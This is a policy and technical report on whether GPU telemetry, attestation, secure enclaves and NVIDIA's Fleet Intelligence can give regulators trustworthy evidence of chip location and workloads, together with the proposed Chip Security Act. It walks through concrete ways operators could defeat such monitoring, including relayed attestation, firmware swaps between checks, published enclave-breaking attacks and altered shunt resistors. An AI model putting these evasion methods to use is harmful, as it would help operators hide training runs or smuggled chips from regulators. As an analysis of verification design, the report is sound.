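The report format leaves room for telemetry. Besides the measurements, the signature covers up to 1,024 bytes of free-form data, which NVIDIA uses to identify the driver and firmware. Nine four-byte readings take up 36 bytes, so an otherwise empty field could hold 28 seconds of telemetry sampled once a second. The standard doesn't prevent NVIDIA from adding readings there, but the firmware that builds the report would have to collect them.

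### The time between two checks

A nonce shows that a signature is new, but the signed measurements can be older. DMTF's standard allows a device to report that it cannot take new measurements on request. A verifier who wants new measurements from such a device has to reset it first. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) likewise describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch.

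An H100 keeps the same firmware until its next reset, so a valid report on Monday at noon describes the firmware from the last reset until the next one. But the regulator doesn't know when the next reset happens. An operator could reset the GPU on Monday afternoon, run an older release with a known flaw overnight, and reset it again before Tuesday's check. The chip derives its attestation key the same way each time, so once the original firmware is restored it signs with the same key as on Monday, and no field in NVIDIA's result counts resets.

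Frequent, unpredictable checks make it hard for an operator to run other firmware between attestations. If the regulator sends requests at random moments, 24 a day on average, an operator who runs other firmware for six hours has about a 0.25% chance (e^−6) of receiving no request in that time. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool runs checks daily unless a user asks for more, which leaves far more time between them. An encrypted session with the GPU can also help. Nertney explains that the session's keys disappear when the GPU resets, so a session that has stayed open since the last attestation rules out a reset in between.

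Neither method helps verify the 310-watt reading. Firmware stays the same between resets, so a few checks can support a claim about a whole week. But power draw changes from one second to the next, and a chip can start a training job immediately after a check without resetting or altering any of its measured settings. Even if the regulator requested a report every second, it would get the same 64 hashes each time.

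### A genuine chip in the wrong place

The regulator's request crosses a network and a host that the operator controls, so the operator can forward it to any GPU it can reach. Remote use is a normal part of the design, and Intel's instructions allow the server with the GPU to be local or remote, as long as the GPU's driver runs on that server.

Suppose a regulator asks the GPU in server 12 to attest, and the operator forwards the request to a spare chip elsewhere. The reply will be valid but will contain the spare's identity. A regulator who checks only that the chip is genuine will accept it, but one who compares the identity with a list of declared chips will notice the mismatch. Each GPU has its own key, so one idle chip cannot attest for the others, although it could solve a computing puzzle on their behalf.

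The list does not help if the right chip is in the wrong place. An operator could secretly resell a hundred H100s to a buyer abroad who agrees to leave a small program running that answers attestation requests. Each reply would contain the correct identity, a valid signature and the regulator's own nonce, but none of the signed fields gives a location, so the regulator would wrongly conclude that the chips were still in the building.

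Timing could expose some relays. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a chip 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. The operator cannot shorten that delay. To measure it, the regulator must know how long a nearby chip takes to produce a report, to within a few milliseconds, and must send the request from a machine close to the declared site. A relay to another server in the same building would add too little delay to detect.

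Even when every declared chip is present and attests correctly, the operator can swap readings between chips, because only the host links the readings to the attestation reports.

### Attesting the CPU and GPU together

The host is the weak point in all these cases, so the obvious remedy is to attest its software too. Some Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host's operating system cannot read or change. The processor produces a signed report on the software inside the virtual machine. Intel calls this report a quote. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes Intel's version, in which a special component on the processor signs the quote with an attestation key, and a key certified by Intel signs the attestation key, much as on the GPU.

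Composite attestation combines the two reports. RFC 9334 gives the example of a large network router, in which each slot produces evidence about itself and a main slot collects it all for the verifier. In Intel's service, the client gathers a quote from the processor and a report from each of up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, and returns one token with both sets of results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token.

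If the kernel driver, NVML and the monitoring agent that report the 310-watt reading are all part of a virtual machine the regulator has approved, the processor's quote shows that the approved versions were there at launch. The agent can then sign each batch of readings with a key that exists only inside that machine. The GPU still doesn't sign the wattage, but the regulator knows which programs read it and passed it on.

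The processor's report has to cover the driver because the GPU's report does not. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a separate step for confirming that the GPU driver is an official NVIDIA release, and calls the driver the root of trust for attesting the GPU. The driver also links the two reports. Intel's client collects them independently, and two valid reports don't by themselves show that the processor and GPU are working together. If the virtual machine contains the genuine driver, the driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and readings that arrive through the session come from that GPU.

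The quote records the virtual machine's state only at launch. Someone with administrator rights inside it could replace NVML later, unless the approved image prevents this. The developer on NVIDIA's forum suggested doing so with IMA and dm-verity, two Linux features that check files against known hashes. The regulator also has to know the correct measurement, which means building the image itself or reviewing every update. Ordinary customers of confidential computing don't have this problem because they choose their own software.

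The operator also keeps control of the hardware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a hostile host can move a GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another, or detach and reattach it. An operator could take a GPU away from the approved machine at night and train on it elsewhere. The approved machine would then have no readings to sign for those hours, so the regulator would see a gap in the record instead of a false figure, unless the operator had extracted a signing key by physically attacking the hardware.

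## Would a secure enclave protect the readings from the chip's owner?

A secure enclave would stop an operator from changing the 310-watt reading by replacing NVML or editing the driver, because both would run in memory that the host's software cannot alter. But the operator could still run the GPU without the enclave. Researchers have also broken the leading enclaves several times since 2025. Some of these attacks used equipment that costs under $1,000 and required access to the server, which the operator always has.

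### How an enclave reaches the GPU

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected only part of a program. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

The hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, can normally read everything in their memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate key and decrypts it only inside the chip. AMD's processors also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, so the hypervisor cannot overwrite those blocks.

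Intel does not consider a GPU a complete enclave by itself, so it has to work with a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to that machine, and the NVIDIA driver inside it agrees on secret session keys with the GPU's firmware. The GPU cannot read the machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends count the messages, so the receiver rejects any old message the host resends.

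In this mode, the GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* scanned all 4.2 million register addresses that a host can reach on an H100. About 8% returned a value in normal mode, but only 0.02% did in confidential computing mode.

### Which steps would it protect?

If the regulator-approved virtual machine image contains the driver, NVML and the signing agent, the enclave protects a reading at only some stages of its path.

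| Stage | Does the enclave protect it? | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor circuit | No | Alter the circuit on the board |
| GPU firmware | No, NVIDIA's signature does | Install an older signed release, which attestation would show |
| Link from GPU to driver | The contents, but not all the control data | Block messages, and perhaps reorder them |
| Kernel driver, NVML and agent | Yes, if the image blocks later changes | Shut down the virtual machine |
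| Network and database | The agent's signature protects each batch | Withhold batches |

The enclave protects the stages that are easiest to attack today, where an administrator only has to change a file, but the link to the GPU has a smaller weakness. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the driver and GPU encrypt their commands and replies but leave some accompanying data readable, including the markers that show each side's position in the queue. A host that changed the markers might repeat, reorder or skip commands. Someone would have to test whether this could make the monitor miss a reading or accept an old one.

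### The suspect owns the machine

A cloud customer uses a confidential virtual machine to keep data from the cloud company. The customer chooses the software and wants the protection to work. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware. The design assumes that the company can be trusted with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. A regulator investigating an operator cannot trust the operator with either.

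The operator's job would also have to run inside the enclave. In confidential computing mode, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine, and only the driver in that machine can use it. The regulator's monitor therefore has to share the virtual machine with the job it is measuring. The operator could run the job as a user without administrator rights, but the regulator would then depend on Linux and the NVIDIA driver to keep the job from interfering with the monitor. Memory encryption protects the virtual machine from the hypervisor, but does not separate programs inside it.

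The operator can also switch the protection off. Nertney explains that the hypervisor sets each GPU's mode and can change it by resetting the chip. The hypervisor can also disconnect the virtual machine from the network or cut the GPU's power, and NVIDIA does not count either as an attack the mode should prevent. These outages expose none of a cloud customer's data, but an operator under investigation could use one to train without leaving a record.

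The regulator would see a gap in the readings, but honest operators have gaps too. If 1% of chips in a fleet of 10,000 are normally offline for repairs, about 100 are missing at any time, and an operator might hide a training run of that size by passing its chips off as under repair. It would look suspicious if the same 100 chips disappeared together every night, so the operator would have to use different ones or explain the pattern.

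Even when the mode is on, an operator could start a job on a GPU that had not passed attestation unless the approved image let only the monitor mark the GPU as ready. The driver refuses work until the GPU is marked ready, but either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user can mark it, according to the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025).

### What the GPU reports in confidential computing mode

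The readings available from NVIDIA's H100 depend on which of three settings it uses. CC-Off is normal operation, CC-On activates all the protections, and CC-DevTools lets programmers use profilers while the data stays encrypted.

| Source of information | CC-Off | CC-On | CC-DevTools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine NVML readings, inside the virtual machine | Available | Probably available, since NVIDIA lists no restriction | Probably available |
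| Performance counters used by profilers | Available | Disabled | Available |
| Readings through the baseboard management controller | Available | "Card health" only | "Card health" only |

NVIDIA does not say directly what happens to the nine readings in confidential computing mode. Its release notes list many programming functions that do not work in this mode, but no NVML readings. Intel's attestation software also uses NVML in this mode, so the library itself must work. A classifier that needs only the nine readings could therefore probably run there. It is less clear whether the newer GPM metrics, which track power draw more closely than the old utilisation figure, would be available, because NVIDIA does not specify whether its rule on performance counters covers them.

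CC-DevTools mode would give a monitor more detail, but GPUs in this mode fail attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The regulator would therefore have to accept them without that check.

The mode also weakens the separate route through the management controller. Neither of NVIDIA's white papers defines "card health", so it is unclear whether the controller can still report power. The regulator might get better-protected readings from inside the virtual machine but lose a second set to compare them with.

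### Hiding the work and reporting on it

NVIDIA disables the performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a GPU is doing. A regulator's workload classifier makes the same kind of inference from other readings.

The conflict is sharpest in the cloud. A provider can monitor its tenants well where it manages the driver and NVML itself. When a tenant rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU assigned to it, the driver runs inside the tenant's machine, so the tenant could falsify the readings. The provider could still check the GPU's power through the management controller, but confidential computing mode limits what the provider can see there to card health. A tenant hiding a training run would have a good reason to ask for this protection, and it reduces speed only slightly. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance for inference on its Blackwell GPUs.

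The classifier could run inside the enclave and send out only a signed "training" or "not training". This would keep the customer's activity more private, but the regulator would lose the raw readings it needs to spot copied records. The classifier would also be on the operator's machine, where anyone who broke the enclave could study it and design ways to disguise training from it.

Requiring confidential computing mode everywhere would also disrupt legitimate training. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without sending it through the main processors' memory. Large training runs rely on fast communication between servers, so developers of permitted runs would have grounds to object. At a site that claims to do only inference, the restriction could help, because chips kept in this mode would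 be less useful for large training runs.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Three physical attacks appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. The last, TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to an Ars Technica article republished by Wombatech (2025). More attacks followed in 2026, and some need no physical access. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

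| Attack | Published | Platforms affected | What the attacker gains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrets from protected memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing mode | Attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines | Under $1,000 |
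| BadFuse | May 2026 | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys | Software only |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Control over which old data a protected machine uses; forged TDX attestation reports | A small, low-cost device |
| Mior | September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory; forged attestation reports | Software only |

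TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for GPU telemetry. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the stolen processor keys let an attacker run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs without enclave protection while the GPU still passes attestation. An operator with such a key could run the monitoring agent as an ordinary program, feed it any wattage and sign the result as if it came from the approved virtual machine. The regulator would again be relying on whatever the host reports.

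The DDRop attack could replay old readings inside the enclave. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected processors check whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current, so a protected machine may keep using old data. If that data were Monday's power readings, the agent might sign them on Tuesday with a genuine key. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An operator already has both, while an outsider would struggle to get them.

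XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports, without the operator opening the server. SEV-SNP is meant to stop malicious hypervisors, so AMD cannot dismiss this as a physical attack.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail, SC Media reports. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changing the memory-encryption hardware inside processors, and it is unrealistic to wait for that. Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that resisted this class of attack, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

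NVIDIA's position is less clear. In its white papers, it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but promises protection against basic ones, including devices that intercept data on PCIe connections and DDR memory. TEE.fail intercepts data on DDR memory. That memory belongs to the processor, so NVIDIA could say that Intel and AMD are responsible for protecting it, but NVIDIA's own confidential computing mode depends on their protection.

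### Are enclaves still useful to a regulator?

Monfared and colleagues argue in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), are a poor foundation for monitoring AI chips. They cite a long series of successful attacks, which they attribute to "a persistent mismatch between TEE threat models and real-world adversaries". They accept that confidential computing mode offers some protection for telemetry, but it does not guarantee an accurate account of how much computing a GPU does. They instead propose timed computing tasks that do not rely on the enclave.

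The main reply is that a cheap attack can still be risky for the operator. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a guarded data centre vouch for the machines inside, since an attacker must physically reach a server to install a device on it. But a regulator may suspect that very organisation, so inspectors or another outside party would have to do the vouching.

Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on servers and return without warning to check them. At a site with 125 eight-GPU servers, where the regulator accepts each processor's key only for its own server, an operator would have to open 13 servers to falsify about a tenth of the readings. If inspectors check ten servers at random and a broken seal always shows, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one that was opened. That may deter a company that wants to keep looking compliant, but a state willing to risk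 exposure might go ahead. The seals would not detect Mior, because it leaves the case closed.

Chipmakers can also make physical attacks harder. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks (TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These chips are for embedded systems, so they would not protect the processors in today's AI servers. A regulator could also require a purpose-built enclosure around the whole server.

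Key revocation works only if someone discovers the theft. An operator who copies a key and removes the device has no reason to reveal the theft, and signatures made with the stolen key look the same as genuine ones. A regulator who spotted forged readings could ask the chipmaker to revoke the key, but the chipmaker would have to agree.

Updating the firmware may not help either. AMD ties its newer attestation keys to the firmware version to stop someone who breaks old firmware from passing it off as a newer release. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that this protection fails on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, because software alone can extract the secret from which the chip derives those keys. Once an operator has that secret, a regulator cannot trust any report signed by that processor, whichever firmware version it lists.

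## What can NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence establish today?

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA's service for monitoring data-centre GPUs over the internet. Its software runs as an ordinary program on the operator's host and does not depend on a secure enclave. On the newest chips, it can show that a genuine GPU with known firmware answered a recent check. Its evidence about the GPU's location and workload is much weaker because it depends on the operator's honesty.

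### From optional service to compliance tool

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as an optional tool that customers would install themselves to spot power spikes, overheating and failing parts. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN tried it early, and NVIDIA made it generally available for free in May 2026.

Fleet Intelligence's purpose widened on 30 November 2026, while the US government was scrutinising NVIDIA's compliance with export controls. NVIDIA said it "will require" the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs. The press release describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the export-control agency, but gives no start date for the requirement. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with hundreds of thousands in NVIDIA's own DGX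 Cloud.

Some sellers have a reason to adopt Fleet Intelligence anyway. Martin reports that the November export rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told him the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

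### What the agent sends

The agent is a program that the customer installs on each server. NVIDIA publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone modify it. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page shows that the agent gets its GPU readings through the driver, NVML and DCGM, the same host software that an operator could replace to falsify the 310-watt reading. The agent collects data on power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use, NVLink, the network and the host, and exports it to NVIDIA's cloud.

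According to NVIDIA's *Usage* page, an administrator enrols a server by obtaining a token, a kind of password, from NVIDIA's website and giving it to the agent. The agent exchanges it for a second token, which it stores on the host and uses whenever it exports data. This second token shows that the data came from someone with access to an enrolled server. NVIDIA's documentation does not describe the GPU or the agent signing the readings themselves.

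An operator could therefore edit the agent and rebuild it, and could probably also copy the token and send invented readings without running the agent. Customers can read the open source code to check what leaves their network, but NVIDIA can't tell from that code which version a particular host is running.

The integrity check is separate from the telemetry. Once a day, or on demand, the agent obtains a signed attestation report from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail result. The agent also stores the address of a nonce service, which suggests that NVIDIA, not the operator, chooses the random number (nonce) in each request.

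According to NVIDIA, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs get this check. The service collects telemetry from Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, without it. Hopper chips can produce attestation reports, so the limit comes from the service, not the chips' basic abilities.

The table applies the six evidence properties to a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU whose operator may be dishonest.

| Property | "This chip exists and runs known firmware" | "This chip is at this site" | "This chip ran this workload" |
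|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Yes, the chip signs with its own key | No, the customer supplies the location | No, the readings carry no signature from the chip |
| Integrity | Yes | No, the customer can change the location | No, host software can change the readings |
| Freshness | Yes, at the time of each check | No | No, the host can replay old readings |
| Completeness | Enrolled chips only | Enrolled chips only | Enrolled chips only, and only while the agent runs |
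| Accuracy | High, since the firmware either matches or does not | Only as good as the customer's label | Power usually within about 5%, if nobody altered it |
| Relevance | Direct | Direct, if the label is true | Indirect, because a classifier has to interpret the readings |

### A genuine chip with known firmware

The signed check gives good evidence that a particular Blackwell chip exists and was running approved firmware at the time of the check. An operator can run other firmware between daily checks, but can't fake a chip or pass one chip off as another without a stolen key.

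The check covers only the chips the operator enrols. NVIDIA could compare the inventory with its sales records, but it sells many GPUs through server makers and may not know who owns each one. An operator can also stop the agent or remove a server from the service, each with a single command. NVIDIA documents both commands because honest customers need them for repairs and retiring old machines, so a chip may disappear from the record for an innocent reason.

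Even so, the check makes secret resale harder. Suppose a Malaysian company enrols 1,000 Blackwell GPUs and secretly ships 200 of them to China. Without the check, the company could keep sending invented readings for the missing chips. The check requires those chips to respond to NVIDIA every day, so the buyer must run the agent, or a program that forwards its requests, on machines connected to the outside world. If the buyer stops doing this, the company must explain why 200 chips no longer respond.

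An H100's listing in the inventory does not establish that the operator still has the card. The model, serial number and readings all come from host software, so an operator who had sold the card could probably keep it listed indefinitely.

### Where is the chip?

Fleet Intelligence organises servers by "compute zone", a group of machines in one location, such as a data centre, state or country (NVIDIA, *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, v1.1). New servers appear as "Unassigned" until the customer chooses a zone. The Malaysian company could leave its 200 smuggled GPUs assigned to the Malaysian zone, and they would still pass the daily integrity check.

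NVIDIA's attestation services also collect the IP address of each GPU that uses them. An IP address usually reveals the country, but the buyer could make a GPU appear to be in Malaysia by routing its traffic through a server there.

A customer can also download the inventory as a plain-text CSV file, which anyone can edit. A BIS auditor who received only this file would have to trust that the customer had not changed it. The auditor would do better to get the record directly from NVIDIA, though its zone labels would still come from the customer.

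Network delay can give stronger evidence of location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a method in which servers at known places, called landmarks, send signals to a chip and time its replies. Satellite positioning works poorly because its signals can be faked and often don't reach the inside of a data centre.

As with relayed attestation requests, the speed of light in fibre sets the limit. If the chip answers after *t* milliseconds, its distance *d* from the landmark is at most

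*d* ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 kilometres, so it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, from which a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but network congestion can also slow the reply of a nearby chip.

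The chip has to sign the reply, or any computer near the landmark could answer for it. Signing takes time, which enlarges the circle. If signing took half a second, the circle's radius would be 50,000 kilometres, more than the distance around the Earth, unless the verifier subtracted the signing time.

Delay can distinguish distant countries much better than neighbouring ones. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not rule out a site in China. The method also cannot show which building a chip is in, or who is using it.

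IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software version of location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends adding a central registry of chips, which would also help identify chips that never respond.

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated an optional feature that used network delay and the GPUs' confidential computing functions to indicate which country a chip was in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters at the time that Fleet Intelligence could indicate the country but would not elaborate on whether it could be used to prevent smuggling. For location, the user guide describes only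 the zones that customers assign and no delay measurement.

NVIDIA will therefore need to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. An inspector can count the chips in the building and compare their identities with the signed reports, though the result is only certain for the day of the visit.

### What was the chip running?

Fleet Intelligence displays graphs of power, temperature and utilisation, but it does not label jobs as training or inference. A regulator would have to export the readings and run a classifier on them, and the result would have the same weaknesses as any host-reported log.

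An operator could do some misreporting without new code, because the agent's settings let them switch off particular monitoring components and change how often it collects data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier usually examines 30 seconds at a time, so if the agent collected one reading a minute, each window would contain at most one reading.

Another setting gives the address of the DCGM service the agent reads from, because some clusters run DCGM separately from the agent. An operator could try pointing the agent on a training server to DCGM on an inference server, so that the agent sends genuine readings from the wrong GPUs. NVIDIA might notice that the GPU identities did not match, but the documentation does not describe a check for this.

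The daily integrity check covers firmware and settings, not activity. Fleet Intelligence can make it easier for a cloud company to monitor its tenants, since the company controls the host and wants accurate data. But it gives a regulator investigating that company little evidence about workloads.

### The dispute over mandatory tracking

In late July 2025, China accused NVIDIA of putting tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its chips. NVIDIA replied in early August that its AI chips contained "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware", according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. NVIDIA's December announcement of Fleet Intelligence repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

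Fleet Intelligence is consistent with these denials. The customer installs the software and can remove it, and its agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU works. But because the owner controls the agent, its data is weak evidence against the owner. A tracking function that the owner could not disable would give American regulators better evidence, and would also be much closer to what China objected to.

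In the United States, the dispute centres on the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025. The House version would require chipmakers to include technology to verify the location of their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in an MIT Technology Review article published on 12 November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, NVIDIA's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

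The account comes from one lawmaker with an interest in the bill, who said that NVIDIA never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. In October, it had avoided a question about using Fleet Intelligence against smuggling and said that the number of diverted chips was "insignificant".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on the H100. It also argues that adding location would take little technical work because chips already send out temperature and power data. That is true, but the operator could falsify a location sent this way as easily as Fleet Intelligence's power readings.

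It is harder to tell whether a tracking system would work against owners who try to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that cheaters can easily fake a device's self-reported location, and that the technology is untested at scale. Customer-assigned zones are at least as easy to fake.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that they would still be a cheap deterrent, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is a good argument if each chip signs its own reply, but if the owner only types in a label, faking a thousand locations is hardly more work than faking one.

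The bill's text has become more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The mechanism could be:

- regular inspections of the buyer's site;
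- regular statements from an American or otherwise approved company that it can account for all the chips;
- timed location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the department thinks gives significant confidence.

The company statements that the text calls "attestations" are promises by people and involve no signature from the chip, so a company could comply without any technical evidence. Fleet Intelligence as documented would not qualify as a timed location check, but NVIDIA could add one, or the department could accept the tool under the last option.

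Huizenga's text does not oblige the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, but it does not forbid them. The requirement covers chips that companies export to foreign countries or transfer within them. The text would also make the department study how easily owners could tamper with each method and what tampering at scale would cost them. The text does not address whether a chip is training a model.

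The Act had not passed by early December 2026, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year and wants to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the system verifying the licence before the chip could connect.

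## What would telemetry need before it could serve as evidence?

An operator can change the 310-watt reading today because the GPU does not sign it. Signing it would take new firmware or hardware, and a signature alone would leave several ways to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a regulator would need before using their classifier against an operator. All three are hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions built into a chip or its firmware that help others verify or enforce rules.

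### The three requirements

Telemetry would need a read path that the operator cannot tamper with. The monitoring program would read values from a protected area inside the GPU, or from firmware verified by secure boot, instead of from a library file on the host. The GPU would also need to sign its readings together with the regulator's nonce, using a key rooted in its hardware, so that the operator could not alter them in transit or resend old ones. Finally, the monitoring software would need to be attested. The attestation would have to cover the program, the classifier's weights and the code that prepares the classifier's inputs, or the operator could install a version that labels every job as inference.

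| Property of good evidence | Tamper-resistant read path | Signed channel | Attested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | No | Yes, if each chip has its own key | No |
| Integrity | Until the chip signs the reading | After the chip signs it | During the analysis |
| Freshness | No | Yes, through the nonce | No |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | No | No | No |
| Relevance | No | No | Partly, since the approved classifier stays in place but can still be wrong |

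The largest gap is that signing records doesn't ensure the regulator receives all of them. The operator's host still delivers them, and it can delete a signed record as easily as an unsigned one.

Signing does not make a reading accurate. If a GPU measures its power with shunt resistors, an operator can solder an identical resistor on top of each one, which halves the resistance and therefore the reported power. A GPU drawing 620 watts would then report 310, and genuine firmware would sign that figure. Overclockers already use this trick to get past power limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that a security module's output is only as trustworthy as its input. To catch the altered resistors, a regulator would need counters inside the chip, a sealed case around the board or an outside measurement.

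The software requirement covers less if the classifier runs on the regulator's own computers, because only the firmware that collects and signs the readings then needs attestation. The requirement applies in full if the classifier runs at the operator's site, for example to keep the readings private.

### A signed record, field by field

Suppose the GPU's firmware collects the nine readings every second, builds one record a minute, signs it and gives it to the host to deliver. The sizes in this table assume four bytes per reading, 384-bit hashes and a signature of matching strength.

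| Field | Bytes | Falsification it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 16 | Reporting another chip's readings |
| Firmware measurement | 48 | Running firmware that misreports |
| Regulator's nonce | 32 | Replaying old records |
| Record number | 8 | Withholding records unnoticed |
| Time on the chip's own clock | 8 | Shifting readings to another hour |
| Lifetime energy total | 8 | Hiding work during a gap |
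| 60 sets of nine readings | 2,160 | (the evidence itself) |
| Hash of the previous record | 48 | Rewriting a log that the operator stores |
| Signature over all the other fields | 96 | Altering or inventing any of them |

The chip identity reveals when an operator submits an inference GPU's records in place of a training GPU's. The firmware measurement shows which code took the readings. Because this measurement appears every minute, an operator can no longer run an old release overnight undetected by restoring the approved one before a daily check.

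The nonce limits when the chip could have signed the record. If the regulator sends the nonce at 14:00:00 and the record arrives at 14:01:05, the chip must have signed it during those 65 seconds. One nonce a minute can serve a whole fleet, because each signature also covers the chip's identity.

The record number comes from a monotonic counter, which can only go up. O'Gara and colleagues note that the counter must keep its value when the power goes off, but that flash memory wears out if the chip writes to it too often. Saving a number that changes every minute would take more than half a million writes a year. They suggest saving it at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge for a final save if the power fails. A cheaper design rounds the number up at each restart, but the skipped numbers would then make an ordinary restart look like withheld records.

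The hash chain is most useful if the operator stores the log and sends the regulator only the latest hash. An inspector who later asks for the March records can recompute every hash from March onwards, and any change will produce a mismatch with the regulator's hash. An operator who extracts the signing key in June therefore cannot change the March records without being detected.

The amount of data is small. At about 3.1 megabytes per GPU per day, readings from 100,000 GPUs total 311 gigabytes a day. The other fields raise the total to about 349 gigabytes, an average of 32 megabits a second, which a home internet connection could carry. Signing every second instead of every minute would repeat those fields 86,400 times a day for each GPU and raise the total to about 2.6 terabytes.

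### What a gap can reveal

Suppose the regulator receives nothing from a GPU between 01:00 and 02:00. If the next record's number is 61 higher than the last one's, the chip made 60 records that never arrived, and the regulator can demand them. If the number is only one higher, the chip made no records during that hour, as it would in a power cut or a repair. The regulator can check that explanation against the GPU's lifetime energy total, which will have barely risen if the GPU was switched off but will have risen by 0.65 kilowatt-hours if it trained at 650 watts.

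Today's energy counter cannot support this test because it resets when the driver reloads. O'Gara and colleagues propose "secure meters" that users cannot reset. The meters could also count arithmetic operations, so a regulator could compare the total directly with a legal threshold. They would have to run whenever the chip does, regardless of which firmware the operator loads.

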